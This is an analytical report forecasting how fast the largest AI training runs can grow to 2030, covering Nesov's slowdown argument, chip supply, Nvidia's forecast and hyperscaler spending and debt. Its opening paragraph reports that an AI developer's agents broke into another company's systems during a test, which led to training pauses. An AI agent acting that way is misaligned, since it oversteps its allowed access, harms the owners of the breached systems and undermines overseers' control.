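In 2026 developers also paused some training for reasons unrelated to chips or money. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

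The chips for these runs already existed, and a developer with long rental contracts normally has to pay for them whether it trains or not. A two-week pause takes up 13% of a run planned for three and a half months. The developer loses that compute if it keeps to its release date, but not if it finishes the run two weeks later. During the pause it can use the chips for other work, although OpenAI's September pause also covered some evaluation and inference with its most capable models. The pauses probably had a small effect on training compute in 2026 if they lasted weeks, but the effect would be much larger if they lasted months.

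## How fast the largest training runs can grow to 2030

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, partly because training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Developers will have little reason to keep lengthening runs after about 2027. Without longer runs, the trend is about 3.6-fold a year, almost the same as the 3.55-fold yearly growth that Vladimir Nesov found in the peak speed of the leading training systems from 2022 to 2026. Developers can keep up that pace only with more and better chips, so the forecasts for 2030 differ mainly over how much developers can spend.

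### Nesov's argument for a slowdown

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that developers increased training compute by a factor of 2.35 a year by spending more on each training system, and by a further factor of 1.4 a year through better price-performance. The table extends both rates, assuming runs of three and a half months in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. The figures for 2026 and 2028 and the $770 billion for 2030 are Nesov's, and the rest are calculated from his rates.

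| Year | All-in cost of the system | Peak FLOP/s | Compute of one run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $22–28 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | $140 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030, if spending keeps rising | $770 billion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁹ |
| 2030, if spending stops at the 2028 level | $140 billion | 3 × 10²² | 1 × 10²⁹ |

Nesov calls a $140 billion training system "borderline plausible," but he thinks nobody will build one for $770 billion unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then. Without that success, budgets stop rising and training systems grow only 1.4 times a year, through better price-performance. At that rate, it would take another 22 years to repeat the growth of about 2,000-fold projected from 2022 to 2028.

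The arithmetic is sound, so the argument depends on how much one company can spend on one system. Some spending plans have already passed the level that Nesov considered borderline. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, compared with $88.1 billion on all its investments in 2026. Nesov notes that a company can put two years of purchases into one training system. On that basis, a $770 billion system would take $385 billion a year, 75% more than Amazon plans to spend on everything in 2026.

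But a company that spends $385 billion a year won't put all of it into one training system, because it also has to serve users and run experiments. SpaceX also rents out many of its chips. A $770 billion system is still unlikely by 2030, though more plausible than it was in 2025.

Nesov also expects developers to run short of text. A model that uses only a small part of its parameters on each token could need 1,400 trillion tokens for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 35 times the size of the largest disclosed dataset. Developers might then spend the compute on video or reinforcement learning, or decide that such a large run isn't worth the money.

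### The factory-side reply

A commenter on Nesov's post proposed estimating growth from chip production instead. Computing power per unit of silicon would grow by a factor of 1.35 a year, output of AI chips by 1.65, and the share of chips used in the largest run by 1.5. Together these give growth of about 3.4 times a year, close to Nesov's 3.55. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a forecast by Dean with matching rates, but applies the 1.35 to the number of chips and the 1.65 to their efficiency.

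In this model, too, some of the growth has to end. Once AI chips take up most of TSMC's leading-edge capacity, their output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. The share used in one run can't keep rising either. The commenter expected output to grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year after that and chips to improve by a factor of 1.2 a year, for combined growth of 1.56 times a year.

Whether compute grows 1.4 or 1.56 times a year after the slowdown hardly matters by 2030. If the slowdown starts in 2028, two years of growth multiply compute by 2.0 at the lower rate and 2.4 at the higher one. The year in which the slowdown starts matters much more, because one extra year of 3.55-fold growth increases compute more than two years at either slower rate. Over decades, the difference between the slower rates is large, and the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years at 1.56 times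 a year instead of 22 at 1.4.

### Where the two sides met

Nesov treated lower margins as a one-time gain, but he reconsidered whether spending would stay flat. The largest projects of the dot-com boom, around 2000, cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could spend about $80 billion a year. If AI companies' yearly spending likewise triples between the late 2020s and 2050, and a training system uses two years of it, the leading system of 2050 would cost $840 billion. Spending would then grow a little under 1.1 times a year. Multiplied by 1.4 for yearly gains in price-performance, this gives compute growth of about 1.55 times a year, and the commenter agreed that the two models now matched. At that rate, training systems would complete the second 2,000-fold increase around 2045.

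The two models reach the same total, but the commenter's has the amount of silicon growing 1.3 times a year, while Nesov's has spending growing only 1.1 times. For both to hold, the price of each square millimetre of silicon, including everything built around it, would have to fall about 15% a year. Nesov doubts that silicon will get cheaper, because wafers are becoming harder to make. Falling margins could sustain such a decline for about six years at most, even if sellers gave up a 90% margin on servers.

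Nesov expects a crash in the early 2030s, with bankruptcies among AI and cloud companies, and then faster growth from a lower level, rather than a smooth 10% annual rise in spending. Another participant questioned whether chips would keep improving, since a chip maker whose sales stop growing would probably stop increasing its research too. Nesov agreed that this would make the slowdown worse and described the 1.4 figure as a reference point for adjustments.

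One commenter guessed that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn how to use much larger systems.

### Nesov's projections from 2026

In 2026 Nesov published new estimates for the pre-training of each year's largest model, assuming three months of training in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

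| Year of the model | Power of the chips used | Pre-training compute, FLOP | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | – |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 4.6× |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3.3× |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4.0× |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1.3× |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.2× |

Training compute grows 3.9 times a year from 2026 to 2028 and 2.2 times a year from 2028 to 2031. The second rate includes one large jump, when developers move from Blackwell chips to Rubin, which is much faster at 8 bits. From 2029 to 2031, compute grows about 1.7 times a year, not far above the 1.55 in the 2025 discussion. The slowdown therefore comes about a year later and is milder than in the original argument.

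The later date is partly due to the number format. The 2029 model would train on a system that exists in 2028, with a peak of about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. At constant precision, Nesov's hardware forecast has fallen. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same system would reach about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 40% of what he had projected for 2028 a year earlier.

He also now relies more on chip supply to make his estimates. In 2025 he saw little connection between global chip output and one company's budget. For 2028 to 2030, he starts from SemiAnalysis' estimate of global AI compute and works out a leading developer's share, which is 17 gigawatts at the end of 2028, 28 in 2029 and 40 in 2030. Between a quarter and a third of that goes into the largest pre-training run.

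Jensen Huang has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the 12 gigawatts that a leading developer adds in 2030 would cost $600 billion, whether the developer pays directly or through rent. Nesov's projection for 2030 therefore implies far more spending than his original argument allowed for one training system, although most of the money would go to serving users and to research.

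### Nvidia's forecast in compute

Nvidia expects its revenue to grow 75% in fiscal 2028. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power as the year before, Nvidia will sell

1.75 × 1.35 = 2.4 times as much computing power.

If Nvidia's prices rise 15% and the increase comes on top of the usual trend, the result is 2.4 ÷ 1.15, or about 2.1.

The Rubin generation could raise or lower it, depending on the number format. Based on SemiAnalysis' cost per watt and the chips' published speeds, Rubin offers about 2.2 times as much 8-bit performance per dollar as the GB300, but only about 0.95 times as much at 16 bits. Suppose Rubin makes up 15% of accelerator sales in fiscal 2027 and 80% in fiscal 2028, with GB300s making up the rest.

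| Assumption about price-performance | At old prices | With prices 15% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Usual trend, 1.35 times | 2.4× | 2.1× |
| Shift to Rubin, counted at 8 bits | 2.9× | 2.5× |
| Shift to Rubin, counted at 16 bits | 1.7× | 1.5× |

The same chips and revenue can therefore mean between 1.5 and 2.9 times as much computing power. The 8-bit figure is the better guide once developers have moved most of their training to 8 bits, as Nesov assumes they will.

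Even growth of 2.9 times a year is slower than the past rate of 3.55. At the usual trend, a developer that wants its largest run to grow 3.55 times a year has to raise its share of the chips by half each year, as the factory-side model assumed. Scarce supply explains part of the gap. Gerut (2026) reports in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* that in August Nvidia forecast revenue growth of 70% but put demand growth at 100%. If the factories could meet that demand, computing power would grow 2.7 times. Analysts had expected revenue to grow only 44%, which would mean 1.9 times as much computing power.

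### Can spending keep rising?

Most of the money for AI chips comes from the hyperscalers, which until recently paid for them out of their own earnings. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while their operating cash flow (the cash their businesses generate before investment) grew about 23% a year. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

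In their most recent quarter, the five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. Alphabet's and Meta's spending exceeded their operating cash earlier than Epoch AI's trends for the individual companies suggested. Alphabet had some unusual costs that quarter, including a European fine and a stock of TPU systems for sale (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

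The companies still plan to spend more. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Google says its spending will "increase significantly." Forecasts for 2027 cover slightly different groups of companies:

- Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026.
- Moody's expects the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to go from over $800 billion to over $1 trillion, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*.
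- Bank of America expects up to $1.163 trillion, which would exceed the hyperscalers' cash flow by about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

These forecasts imply growth of roughly 25% to 45%, much less than the 75% Nvidia expects. Both can be right if chips take up more of the hyperscalers' budgets, or if other buyers such as SpaceX and the neoclouds grow faster.

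Analysts expect capital spending to grow slowly after 2027. Their estimates for the five hyperscalers total $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026), which reports figures from S&P Global. If about $0.8 trillion of that falls in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, the other three years average $1.3 trillion, and spending grows only about 9% a year after 2027. This is close to the 10% that Nesov and the commenter settled on. But analysts' long-range estimates have been too low throughout the boom. Their five-year total was $5.3 trillion in August, and Nvidia's forecast for one year was far above theirs.

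Borrowing can fill the gap for some time. The five hyperscalers had raised $255 billion from shares and bonds by early June 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Moody's thinks most of them can take on more debt, but warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually slow their spending.

AI developers have also found lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's computing plans, much of it arranged while the company's revenue was still small. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for TPUs, and Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion, which lenders get back last, pays 8.5%. Another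 $15.2 billion of debt funds five data centres, with partial guarantees from Google.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The case supports that for 2026 and 2027, but it also shows that lenders wanted a large, profitable company to guarantee most of the debt. Google was one of the guarantors, and its free cash flow turned negative soon after. By the autumn some borrowers were in trouble. According to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*, Musk said that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. His company SpaceX competes with those companies, but CoreWeave's bond yields and the lower loan limits for neoclouds also suggest that credit has tightened for them.

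Investors have doubts about the hyperscalers too. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of them to announce a spending cut within six months, PYMNTS reports. JP Morgan Private Bank is more optimistic and expects their combined free cash flow to bottom out in 2027 and turn positive in 2028, according to بيترز in *استمرار التشاؤم تجاه أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي غير مبرر*. But this is partly because it expects capital spending to grow more slowly, so even this favourable outlook means slower growth in compute.

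AI developers' revenue is the best evidence against an early halt. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Reuters reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February, and unnamed sources told Axios in September that it was close to $70 billion.

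OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If that spending grew 75% a year, it would reach about $470 billion in 2030. To match it, revenue would have to grow about 60% a year from $70 billion, much more slowly than it grew in 2026. If spending grew 2.35 times a year instead, it would reach $1.5 trillion, and revenue would have to more than double every year until 2030. Nesov's condition, enormous commercial success, has therefore been partly met, but sustaining his rate of 2.35 times a year would still require several more years of exceptional revenue growth.

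### Scenarios to 2030

The largest run of 2030 depends on what the leading developer spends on compute, what each dollar buys, and how much of its fleet goes into one run:

compute in 2030 = compute in 2026 × growth in spending × growth in price-performance × one-time gain from lower margins × change in the run's share

The table starts from 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, near the middle of the plausible range of 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷. It holds run length, utilisation and number format constant. The base case uses Nvidia's 75% as the growth in spending for all four years. Each of the next eight rows changes one input.

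| Scenario | Spending, per year | Price-performance, per year | Seller's margin | Share of fleet in the run | Growth, 2026–2030 | Compute in 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.75× | 1.4× | 75% | same | 36× | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Nesov's past rate of spending | **2.35×** | 1.4× | 75% | same | 117× | 2.3 × 10²⁹ |
| Spending follows hyperscalers' cash flow | **1.23×** | 1.4× | 75% | same | 9× | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |
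| Spending stays at the 2026 level | **1×** | 1.4× | 75% | same | 4× | 8 × 10²⁷ |
| Chips improve faster | 1.75× | **1.5×** | 75% | same | 47× | 9 × 10²⁸ |
| Chips improve more slowly | 1.75× | **1.3×** | 75% | same | 27× | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Margins fall | 1.75× | 1.4× | **50%** | same | 54× | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |
| The run's share doubles | 1.75× | 1.4× | 75% | **double** | 72× | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| The run's share halves | 1.75× | 1.4× | 75% | **half** | 18× | 4 × 10²⁸ |
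| Everything favourable | 2.35× | 1.5× | 50% | double | 460× | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Everything unfavourable | 1.23× | 1.3× | 75% | half | 3× | 7 × 10²⁷ |

The projected size of the largest training run in 2030 depends most on how fast spending grows. Raising spending growth from 1.23 to 2.35 times a year makes the run 13 times larger, and that range excludes the case in which spending stops rising. Across the ranges considered, the share of the fleet used for the run changes its size fourfold, price-performance 1.8-fold and chip makers' margins 1.5-fold. Price-performance compounds just as spending does, but it has a smaller effect because published estimates of it are much closer together.

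Limits on chip production make some of the higher results unlikely. The world's supply of computing power has recently grown 2.5 times a year, and the developer's fleet grows 2.45 times a year in the base case, so it would need only about its present share of the supply. If its spending grew 2.35 times a year, its fleet would grow about 3.3 times a year, and a developer starting with 11% of the world's computing power would need a third of it by 2030. In the most favourable case, it would need about 65%. Neither share seems likely while several developers compete for chips, unless the factories expand much faster than they have.

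Spending is unlikely to stay at its 2026 level, given Nvidia's orders and the hyperscalers' plans for 2027. The largest training run in 2030 seems most likely to use between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 10 to 100 times the starting figure, or growth of roughly 1.8 to 3.2 times a year. A shift from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic during these years would raise the FLOP count further.

### Other projections

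Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic, arguing that current trends can continue to 2030, when the largest models would use 1,000 times the compute of today's largest and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A thousand times Grok 4's compute would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, well above the likely range. Epoch AI lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Investor sentiment has already weakened.

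*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system's hardware will cost about $200 billion in 2030, with costs growing 1.9-fold a year instead of Nesov's 2.35-fold. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, training compute would grow about 50-fold in four years, reaching 10²⁹ FLOP from the table's starting point. The paper also notes that training runs would last 16 months in 2030 if they kept lengthening at the current rate.

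*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that the compute available for all AI work, including inference, will grow about 4.1 times a year. This rate is the average of Dean's estimate of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3 for total training compute from 2017 to 2023. Budgets were very small at the start of that period, so the average is probably too high for the late 2020s.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that if chip supply were the only limit, the largest training run in 2030 could reach 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. That run would need 100 million H100-equivalents, five times as many as chip makers had sold in total by the end of 2025. The estimate allows for the chips that would go to other developers or serve users.

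Construction times could slow growth even if companies have enough money. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that larger sites take longer to build. xAI finished the first Colossus cluster in 122 days, but sites of more than a gigawatt typically take years, and Epoch AI put the lead time for Meta's Hyperion site at four to five years. Longer construction times have not visibly slowed growth so far. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But the sites for the largest runs of 2030 will probably need several gigawatts each. Companies will have to commit to most of them in 2027 and 2028, when analysts expect the hyperscalers to be spending all the cash they generate.
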